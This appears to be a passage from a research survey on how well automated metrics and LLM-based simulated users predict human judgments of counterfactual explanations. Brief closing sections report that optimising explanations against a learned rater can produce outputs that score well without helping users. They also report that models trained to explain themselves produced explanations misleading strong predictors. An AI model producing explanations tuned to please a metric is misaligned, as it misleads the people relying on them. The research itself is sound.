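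Sixt and colleagues used one method for generating counterfactuals and did not compare those with better and worse scores, so their study doesn't show whether IM1 or IM2 predicts performance. To test this directly, researchers could adapt their design by generating many counterfactuals for the same network. One group would see counterfactuals with good IM1 scores and another would see counterfactuals with poor scores, with the total change kept about the same in both. A third group would see the grid of sorted images from the original study. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one kind of explanation with this grid costs about £1,400.

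## Whether automated scores agree with people's ratings

Testing a metric against people's performance takes a new experiment for every metric and every kind of explanation, but ratings are easier to collect. Researchers can score a set of counterfactuals, ask people to rate the same ones, and check whether the scores and ratings correlate. Felix Liedeker and colleagues did this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (March 2026) and found little agreement.

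### Seven metrics against five ratings

The study used Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype search to generate 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, which covered whether mushrooms are edible, people's obesity on a seven-level scale, and heart disease. Each of the 167 participants, recruited online, rated twelve counterfactuals, which produced 2,004 sets of ratings, or about 24 per counterfactual.

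Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Liedeker and colleagues also combined the five answers into an overall rating.

Four of the seven metrics were sparsity, proximity, closeness to the data and diversity. Two others were the trust score, which compares distances to the target class and to other classes, and the oracle score, which uses a second classifier's prediction. The seventh, completeness, comes closest to measuring faithfulness. It takes the five features that mattered most to the model's original prediction and computes the share of their combined importance that belongs to features the counterfactual changes. If income accounts for half of that importance and only income changes, the counterfactual's completeness is 0.5.

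Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a significant correlation with the overall rating (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). A correlation of that size accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all smaller than 0.1 in either direction. The datasets gave very different results when Liedeker and colleagues analysed them separately:

| Dataset | Metrics most related to ratings | Correlations |
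|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Sparsity, diversity, proximity, closeness | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | None | Weak, in both directions |

Diversity correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity, so some of the near-zero figures for the whole set may come from opposite relationships cancelling out. Those figures therefore don't show that the metrics are unrelated to what people think. But developers who don't know whether a higher score will please or annoy users still have to ask them, which the metrics were supposed to make unnecessary.

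### Adding more metrics

Hvilshøj and colleagues advised reporting several scores together, in the hope of using one to find problems that another missed. Liedeker and colleagues tested whether a combination of scores could predict people's ratings. They tried all 127 possible combinations of seven metrics with five kinds of statistical model, on each dataset and for each rating.

They measured success with R², computed on counterfactuals that the model had not seen:

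R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a negative score means the prediction was worse than guessing the average rating. Linear regression averaged −1.25. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did best, with a score of −0.47.

Random forests did somewhat better at predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. Of the 127 combinations of metrics, 95 scored above zero, but the average was only 0.07. The highest score was 0.33, from a combination of three metrics, though the highest of 127 scores usually overstates how well that combination predicts. Predictions got worse with more than three or four metrics.

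These failures are weaker evidence against the metrics than they seem, because the models had so few examples. If the 85 counterfactuals were split about evenly, each dataset had about 28, and each model was trained on about 22 at a time. A linear regression with seven metrics can easily fit noise in 22 examples. By a standard formula for normally distributed data, such a regression can be expected to beat guessing the average only if the metrics explain more than about 35% of the variation in ratings, so a real but modest relationship would also have produced a negative score.

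### What the study could have missed

The shortage of examples also makes the correlations harder to interpret. With 28 counterfactuals, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant, which is almost exactly where the ranges for mushrooms and obesity begin. A true correlation would have to be about 0.5, conventionally considered large, to have an 80% chance of being detected in one dataset. So the heart disease result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship. Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to identify small or medium-sized effects.

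The analysis of all 85 is more sensitive, with an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the trust score's correlation runs from about 0.10 to 0.49, and the interval for a metric with an observed correlation of 0.1 would extend to 0.31. These intervals are too wide to establish that the trust score is better than every other metric.

Some of the significant results may also be due to chance. Seven metrics and six ratings give 42 correlations per dataset, and about two of these would be significant at the usual 5% level even if no metric were related to any rating.

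#### Disagreement between raters

Individual participants agreed little about the same counterfactual, and this would weaken any correlation. If one person finds an explanation satisfying and another finds it useless, no score computed from the explanation can match both. Averaging the ratings removes much of this noise. Let ρ be the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from real differences between the counterfactuals. The reliability of an average over k people is then:

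reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If ρ is as low as 0.1, the average of 24 ratings per counterfactual has a reliability of 0.73, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.43. If ρ were only 0.01, the same correlation would appear as 0.22. Disagreement among raters may have hidden some moderate correlations, but it is unlikely to have reduced a strong correlation to less than 0.1.

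The averages also hide differences in taste. If half the participants prefer short explanations and half prefer thorough ones, sparsity could affect every participant's rating and still not correlate with the average rating.

#### A single method

Every counterfactual came from the same search, which aims for small changes that resemble the target class. Its results may differ little on the very properties that some of the metrics measure, and a narrow range of scores also reduces correlations. If r is the correlation over a wide range of counterfactuals, and the scores in a study are only u times as spread out, the study can expect to find:

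r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Halving the usual spread lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.28. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a valid counterfactual should in principle be independent of the method that generated it, but they accept that testing other methods would make the findings more general.

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A bank checking each letter before sending it uses one method and sees a narrow range of scores, much as in this study. The range is wider when someone is choosing between two very different methods, and the scores may work better there.

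The seven metrics did not include IM1 or IM2, although the counterfactuals came from the method that Van Looveren and Klaise evaluated with them. The most similar metric tested was probably the trust score, which is also a ratio. It had the highest overall correlation, which is mildly encouraging for IM1, but the two metrics can give conflicting results for a particular counterfactual, so IM1 would need its own test.

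### Which end of the scale is good

The answers run from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely not", so a low number is a good rating. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, and the positive ones for obesity as a preference for fuller explanations. Both interpretations are right only if the team reversed the scale before the analysis. Otherwise, both preferences are the other way round, and a better trust score goes with a worse rating.

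An earlier study with the same questions gives some reason to wonder about the later paper's interpretation of the mushroom result. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people about explanations of credit decisions that mentioned one, two or three features. About 35% of answers judged the explanations with one feature detailed enough, compared with 50% for two and 60% for three. The later paper interprets the mushroom result as people finding explanations less detailed when more features change. Without the reversal, the mushroom result would match the earlier one.

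This is only a hint, because the 2024 percentages combine counterfactuals with two other kinds of explanation, and people may want different things from an explanation about mushrooms than from one about credit. The obesity result also fits the earlier study better with the reversal than without it. Checking the raw data would settle the question. The correlations are equally strong either way, so the answer would not change the conclusion that the metrics are poor substitutes for ratings.

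The 2024 study also casts doubt on sparsity as a measure of how understandable a counterfactual is. Liedeker and colleagues report that about three-quarters of participants found the counterfactuals understandable, and that this barely changed with the number of features. Only about 40% found them detailed enough. A method that minimises the number of changes may therefore be improving understandability, which most users were already satisfied with, while reducing detail, which most did not find sufficient.

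### The counterfactuals people make themselves

Researchers can have people produce counterfactuals instead of rating them, then compare these with the output of the usual methods. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had got wrong. The students were told the right and wrong labels for each digit and edited the image to help the classifier label it correctly. Another five students did the same with 30 quick drawings of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

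The students' edits were larger than the changes made by Wachter and colleagues' search, the prototype search and CEM, a method that combines sparse changes with an autoencoder. Half of the students who edited digits were told to make the smallest possible changes. They edited less than the other half, but still much more than the three methods did. In one example, the classifier had labelled a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the methods either made almost invisible changes to a few pixels or failed to find a counterfactual.

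Delaney and colleagues then computed several metrics for both sets of images. The table shows IM1 and the classifier's average confidence over repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off. Low IM1 and high confidence are supposed to be good.

| Source of the images | IM1, digits | IM1, drawings | Confidence, digits | Confidence, drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
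| CEM | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Prototype search | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| REVISE | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| People | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

IM1 ranks the images people made first for digits and second for drawings, so it broadly agrees with what people produced. REVISE ranks first for drawings with a score of 0.99, but it found no counterfactual for many of them, so that score may cover only the easier ones. All five IM1 scores for digits lie between 0.98 and 1.04, a range too narrow to be of much use to a developer. Confidence separates the images people made from the rest far more clearly. Proximity would rank them near the bottom, which is a problem for anyone who assumes that the smallest change is the most natural explanation.

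The human-made images also resembled typical examples of the correct class more than the methods' images did. Delaney and colleagues found these examples with MMD-critic, the method from the 2016 pilot. They conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that draw on prototypes.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The students were correcting the classifier's mistakes. When it had read a badly written 5 as a 3, the obvious fix was to make the digit look more like a typical 5. The case of a low-income applicant is different, because the applicant really does belong to the class that the bank's model assigned. The students also seem to have had no feedback from the classifier while editing, so they could not have known how small a change would be enough.

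Delaney and colleagues averaged all the edited versions of each image before computing the metrics. Averaging cannot have exaggerated the size of the edits, because the averaged image is never further from the original than the individual versions are on average. But it may have smoothed out individual quirks, making the human images look more typical than any one person's drawing. People may also learn best from counterfactuals they would not have drawn themselves, as players in the alien game learned best from the closest ones.

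### Comparing two methods

Closeness to the data agreed with people's judgments in an earlier experiment that compared methods. In *Capturing Users’ Reality* (2021), Förster, Hühn and colleagues developed a search that favours regions where the training data are dense, and tested it on German house prices. They compared it with a version of Wachter and colleagues' search that could handle categories such as heating type. The 46 participants were students, who rated houses near their university so that they would know what was normal there.

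| Houses shown | Realistic, 0 to 3 | Typical, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real houses | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| From the density-guided search | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| From the baseline search | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Random combinations of features | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The new method did significantly better than the baseline on both questions, and its houses seemed about as realistic as real ones. Its counterfactuals typically changed six features, compared with three for the baseline. Participants tended to notice this and to find the new method's houses more suitable for explaining the difference in price, but neither tendency reached the usual level of significance.

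The metric overstated the improvement, though. In the median pair, the density at the new method's counterfactual was about 550 times as high as at the baseline's, but people rated the new method's counterfactuals only 0.28 points higher on a scale of 0 to 3. Even the gap between real houses and random combinations was only 0.64 points. A density score may work well for distinguishing a plausible house from an absurd one but not for predicting which of two fairly plausible houses people will find more believable.

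This result is compatible with the weak correlations in the 2026 study because the two studies tested different things. Förster and colleagues compared a method that uses density with one that ignores it and asked about realism, whereas Liedeker and colleagues compared counterfactuals from one method and asked about several kinds of quality. If Liedeker and colleagues did reverse their scale, their one overall correlation, for the trust score, also suggests that people respond somewhat better to counterfactuals that resemble the target class, as do the results for the German house prices and the students' drawings.

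In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, 2022), participants judged counterfactuals from CARE, a method that takes the training data into account, more practical than ones from Wachter and colleagues' search. But CARE also respected limits on changing attributes such as race and age, and it offered five suggestions instead of one. Participants also rated its explanations first. Any of these differences could have helped CARE, so the study adds less support than its result suggests. As in the 2026 study, people's opinions varied with the dataset.

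Proximity is also somewhat related to people's preferences. In a 20-person pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, proximity matched participants' choices 63.81% of the time.

### Scores that did match

*An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations* reports much better agreement. Its computed measure of an explanation's complexity correlated well with how informative, relevant and readable people found the explanation. That measure describes the text people read, while most of the metrics in the 2026 study describe a point in the data, which may explain part of the difference. Two counterfactuals can be equally close to the training data while one is much easier to read.

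*Counterfactual Editing for Search Result Explanation* (2023) also reports that its metrics were consistent with human judgments. The method explains a search engine's ranking by changing the query, and its metrics include how similar the new query is in meaning and how fluent it sounds. People can judge both directly from a few words, but it is harder for them to judge how dense a region of loan applications is.

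Outside counterfactuals, the evidence mostly suggests that automated scores agree poorly with people's ratings. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (2021) compared computed metrics with the results of perception experiments and concluded that the metrics did not represent what makes an explanation interpretable to people. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) compared the scores of question-answering systems on a public leaderboard with human ratings, and most of the Kendall correlations were below 0.5. Kendall correlation is based on how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order, and it is usually lower than the Pearson correlation that Liedeker and colleagues used. For normally distributed data, a Kendall correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.7, so some of these scores may have tracked human opinion fairly well.

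### A good rating and a better understanding

A metric that matched ratings perfectly would still measure only perceived quality, and counterfactuals tend to do better in ratings than in tests of understanding. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, note that earlier studies based on self-reports consistently favour counterfactuals, while those that measure understanding have mixed results. One negative result came from a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. According to Delaney and colleagues, counterfactuals did not help participants predict the right answers any better than no explanation did, and participants followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

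In Röber and colleagues' own test, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Each person saw ordinary counterfactuals, counterfactuals that gave a range for each feature instead of a single value, scores for how much each feature mattered, or no explanation. While the AI's estimate was on the screen, only the group with ranges came significantly closer to the true price than the group with no explanation. The difference for ordinary counterfactuals was not significant (p = 0.079), and neither were the differences between the kinds of explanation.

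Participants then had to predict the AI's estimates for new houses. None of the explanations made a significant difference. Röber and colleagues describe the earlier advantage of ranges as better understanding, but it could also come from trust. The group with ranges was more willing to let the AI decide, and people generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so staying close to the AI's figure would have improved their estimates.

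## Metrics fitted to human judgments

Studies with people are slow to repeat, and the usual computed scores match people's judgments poorly. Some researchers therefore propose collecting human judgments once and fitting a metric to them. The metric could then predict how people would judge thousands of new counterfactuals without more participants. This works only if the predictions hold for explanations and people outside the original data.

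### People inside the search

An early version of the idea kept people involved throughout. A year before their experiments with rules about aliens, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, looked for decision trees that were accurate and also easy to use, without deciding in advance what makes a tree easy. They generated a large collection of accurate trees by computer, then timed people as they worked out one tree's output for eight examples. A statistical model called a Gaussian process used the times so far to estimate the response time for every untested tree, assuming that similar trees take similar times. People then tried the tree with the lowest value of

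μ − κσ

where μ is the estimated time, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and κ (set to 1) controls how much the uncertainty counts. The search therefore favours trees that are probably quick to use and trees whose times are still very uncertain.

The participants were machine-learning researchers, seven for US census data and nine for mushroom data. Response times fell over ten rounds. The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features for the census data. The search had used none of these measures, so the result suggests that the best proxy depends on the dataset, but with so few participants, none of the differences were statistically significant.

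Lage and colleagues also ran simulations that treated one proxy as the truth, and found that measuring the right quantity on a few examples could identify better models than measuring the wrong quantity on a thousand. This is a good argument for using imperfect human data, but the simulated measurements were exact for each example, and real people vary a lot. In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, people took an average of 31.6 and 30.9 seconds on two trees with different path lengths, too close to tell the trees apart. A full search with samples of that size would have cost about $1,000.

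### Predicting ratings from the text

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) collected all their ratings before fitting language models to them. Their dataset, CounterEval, has 30 scenarios based on the output of counterfactual methods, some of them deliberately poor. In one, the advice to a person at risk of diabetes is to raise their insulin from 160 to 181, although the accompanying text gives the normal range as 16 to 166. In another, the recommendation is a change in place of birth.

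Domnich and colleagues had 206 people rate every scenario on eight scales in an online survey, and kept the answers of 196. They averaged the ratings and sorted the averages into low, medium and high. They then tested how accurately language models could predict the category from the text of the scenario and a definition of the scale. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 63%. Other models, fine-tuned on 80% of the averages, reached up to 85%.

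The 85% is a generous figure, because scenarios in that test had also appeared in the training data with their ratings on other scales. People who found a scenario infeasible usually found it unsatisfying too, so a model that had learned one rating could often guess another. In a stricter test, Domnich and colleagues held back six whole scenarios, and the best model's accuracy was 81%. These are that model's results by scale:

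| Scale | New scenarios, no fine-tuning | New scenarios, fine-tuned | Familiar scenarios, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 50% | 88% | 96% |
| Feasibility | 54% | 67% | 96% |
| Trust | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Completeness | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Consistency | 83% | 88% | 83% |
| Fairness | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| Complexity | 42% | 83% | 75% |
| Understandability | 92% | 100% | 100% |

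Six scenarios provide only 48 averages to predict, so the margin of error on the 81% is at least 11 points either way. It is probably wider, because ratings of the same scenario tend to be correlated. Domnich and colleagues compare their results with the 33% expected from random guessing, but some categories may be much more common than others. No scenario had an average understandability below 3.9 out of 6, so a program that always predicted "high" might do well on that scale.

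Even so, the language models did far better than the standard metrics that Liedeker and colleagues tried to combine. One reason may be that the models' training data include the fact that nobody can change where they were born, which a proximity score does not reflect. The task was also easier because the scenarios ranged from sensible to absurd. A developer choosing between two reasonable counterfactuals would need much finer distinctions. Newer models may do better without fine-tuning, but the ratings have been public since December 2024, so those models may have been trained on them.

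### Which qualities go with satisfaction

A follow-up paper, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), used the same survey to study what satisfaction depends on. It fitted a linear regression that predicted each person's satisfaction with a scenario from that person's other seven ratings. Each extra point for feasibility was associated with 0.36 more points of satisfaction, as was each extra point for trust, which the survey defined as believing that the changes would bring about the desired outcome. Completeness came next, at 0.17. On scenarios not used to fit it, the regression explained about 72% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five ratings explained 58%.

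These results are useful for deciding what to aim for, and they suggest that developers have paid too much attention to keeping changes small and too little to making them achievable. But the regression cannot replace asking people, because its inputs are also ratings. For new scenarios, the language model was least accurate at predicting feasibility and trust, the two qualities most closely related to satisfaction.

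The survey cannot show that greater feasibility causes greater satisfaction, because every participant answered the questions in the same order, with satisfaction first. Participants who rated a scenario low on satisfaction may have lowered their other ratings to match. The ratings overlap heavily, and Domnich and colleagues conclude that people seem to form one general impression of an explanation.

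### One applicant's costs and limits

An average rating hides differences between people. For example, a pay rise may be easy for one applicant to get but impossible for another. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* therefore fits a separate metric to each person. The study used imaginary loan applications with five features: income, credit score, employment, education and the amount requested.

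In the 20-person pilot, participants chose between two counterfactuals for each of 20 refused applications. The researchers used only pairs on which two metrics disagreed: ordinary proximity, and a version that weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants' choices matched ordinary proximity 63.81% of the time, but because of how the pairs were selected, this figure does not estimate how well proximity works in general. The pilot mainly shows that participants disagreed with the researchers about which features are hard to change. For example, one participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less.

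The main study interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time, and led to a model with two stages. The first removes unacceptable counterfactuals, and the second ranks the rest by their cost to that person. It works as follows:

1. *Learn the person's weights.* In the first interview, the participant chooses between two counterfactuals in 25 cases. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning paired choices into a scale, gives each feature i a value βᵢ. The probability that the person would rather change feature i than feature j is exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)). The weight wᵢ is −βᵢ, so it is higher for features the person is reluctant to change.
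2. *Find the person's limits.* In the second interview, the researcher makes the preferred option more demanding in steps, for example by raising the required income by another $500. This continues until the participant switches to the other option or rejects both. One participant refused any credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.
3. *Remove unacceptable options.* The model discards any counterfactual in which a change goes beyond the person's limit.
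4. *Compare the rest.* It predicts that the person will choose the remaining counterfactual with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Suppose an applicant could either earn £10,000 more or borrow £10,000 less, where incomes span £100,000 and loans span £50,000. By ordinary proximity, the higher income is the closer change, with a distance of 0.1 against 0.2. If the applicant's weights are 3 for income and 1 for the loan, the weighted distances are 0.3 and 0.2, so the model predicts that the applicant will borrow less.

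The reported accuracy of 84.37% is 27 correct predictions out of 32, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 93%. The interviews about limits covered 369 cases, but the researchers counted only those in which the participant found both options acceptable, because the second stage is used only to choose between acceptable options. The accuracy is therefore a test of the weights but not the limits. The researchers acknowledge that the model may be overfitted, because they developed it from the same study.

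Another part of the second interview provides better evidence. Each participant saw 15 pairs in which one option had the smaller total change and the other had the lower cost according to that person's weights. Participants chose the lower-cost option in 80.2% of about 600 choices. The weights came from the first interview, so this result tests their predictions on new cases.

However, personal weights lose much of the convenience of a fitted metric. A bank would have to ask every new applicant to make 25 choices, instead of collecting its data once. Limits would be easier to collect, since the researchers suggest that applicants could state them directly.

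None of these tests shows whether a metric works for a different group of people or a new subject. The credit study covered only loans. In CounterEval and the follow-up, the training and testing ratings came from the same 196 people. Another sample from the same website would probably produce similar averages, but specialists might not. Some scenarios were about diabetes, and 88% of the original respondents had no medical background. In the follow-up, rating patterns differed with medical background and machine learning experience, though neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six characteristics.

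### Predicting what people will understand

These metrics predict what people like or would choose, which may be only weakly related to what they understand. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, fitted their metric to people's task performance instead. Their 340 participants used a list of weights, a decision tree or both to predict an AI's output and to change one feature so that the output reversed. The metric is a simulated user with imperfect memory, which chooses between reasoning strategies by weighing likely accuracy against time.

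The simulated user reproduced most of the main findings, including that people found it harder to reverse an output than to predict one. It also fitted people's answers better than ordinary machine-learning models did. Simulated answers are closer to what a developer needs than a predicted rating. But the study did not test counterfactual explanations, because its explanations described the AI as a whole. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also calibrated and evaluated the simulated user with data from the same study.

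A language model can take the participant's place without being fitted to human judgments. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat an experiment by Celar and Byrne that compared counterfactual with causal explanations. The models rated explanations from an app, predicted its answers to new cases and gave their confidence in each prediction. All seven did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence. The two best models reproduced six of the original nine statistical conclusions. This is encouraging, but a developer with a new explanation method would not know which conclusions to believe. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also note that the models may have seen the original study in training.

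#### Changed questions as a test

Other researchers use similar tests for the explanations that language models write about their own answers. In these tests, the explanation is ordinary text, and "counterfactual" refers to a changed input, used as a new question to test what the reader learned from that text. This differs from a counterfactual explanation, where the changed input is itself the explanation.

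In an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find. Chen and colleagues define an explanation's precision as:

precision = predictions that match the model's answers / changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer

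Precision averaged about 80% on yes/no questions. It had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01 to 0.02). Disagreement between raters cannot explain this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. For explanations like these, even a metric that predicted plausibility ratings perfectly would hardly help to find the ones that lead to correct predictions.

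Chen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could replace the people making the predictions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the yes/no questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, 0.50 between one person and another, and 0.34 between GPT-3 and people. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extended this kind of test from classification to longer generated text.

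Later results give more reason for caution. Explanations helped Hong and Roth's two AI judges much more than they helped people. With explanations, 28 people's accuracy on a subset of the questions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% (14 more correct answers out of 700), while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The AI judge's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random yes/no answers. GPT-4 may have matched people better in the 2023 study because those participants had passed a qualifying test and had to judge what the explanation logically implied.

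#### Right answers without the explanation

A language model may also predict correctly without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, including one that identifies people's professions from their biographies. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct class would score 50%. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% given only a description of the task and the names of the classes.

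Adding explanations made little difference. For the class "dentist", one method's explanation contained words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", and another's contained "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored an average of 0.712 on the set of professions that included dentists.

Hiding the class names created another problem, because the highest scores went to an explanation that only revealed which hidden label stood for which class and contained no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation like this in every such test, to show how much a method could gain by revealing what the labels mean. They also recommend using several predictors, more examples that the classifier gets wrong, and tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, so more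 capable models may make better use of explanations.

Instructions may not solve the problem. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a warning in the predictor's prompt that the other model is sometimes wrong. But when Poché and colleagues explicitly told their predictors to simulate the classifier, scores generally fell.

A language model could take the same shortcut with counterfactuals about loans. It could predict most lending decisions from knowing that banks prefer high earners. Its score would then be a poor measure of whether a counterfactual had helped, unless the test included a bank with an unusual rule, such as approving only online applications.

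### Optimising explanations against the metric

A metric can also become less reliable once developers use it to generate explanations. Domnich and colleagues warn that optimising for a language model's ratings could produce explanations that suit the model instead of the user. The rating model is a neural network, so a search for high scores might find something like an adversarial example, with wording or numbers that raise the predicted rating without improving the explanation. Fine-tuning on a few dozen scenarios is unlikely to make the model robust to such examples.

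Even a metric that predicted the ratings perfectly could still favour misleading explanations, because CounterEval's participants rated their trust in an explanation without seeing how the model behaved. At the bank that approves every online application and no paper ones, many applicants might doubt that applying online would be enough to get them a loan, and find a counterfactual that also raised their income to £45,000 easier to believe. A search that maximised trust would then choose the explanation with the unnecessary change, and applicants would wrongly conclude that their income affected the decision.

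Chen and colleagues suggest optimising explanations against an AI predictor's score, which rewards correct predictions instead of approval. The result could still depend on the predictor. In *Would this change your answer?*, models trained to explain themselves produced explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Before that training, their explanations had helped neither, so a developer who checked only a weak predictor would have seen an improvement. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports that having a language model rewrite explanations more fluently did not necessarily make them more useful for prediction.

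Testing with people during the optimisation offers some protection against a model's mistakes. In the 2018 search for easy decision trees, people tried each tree that the statistical model selected, so their answers would have revealed in the same round if a tree was harder than the model predicted. The ten rounds on census data required about 560 timed answers, compared with nearly 50,000 ratings for CounterEval, but this was too few to produce significant differences.
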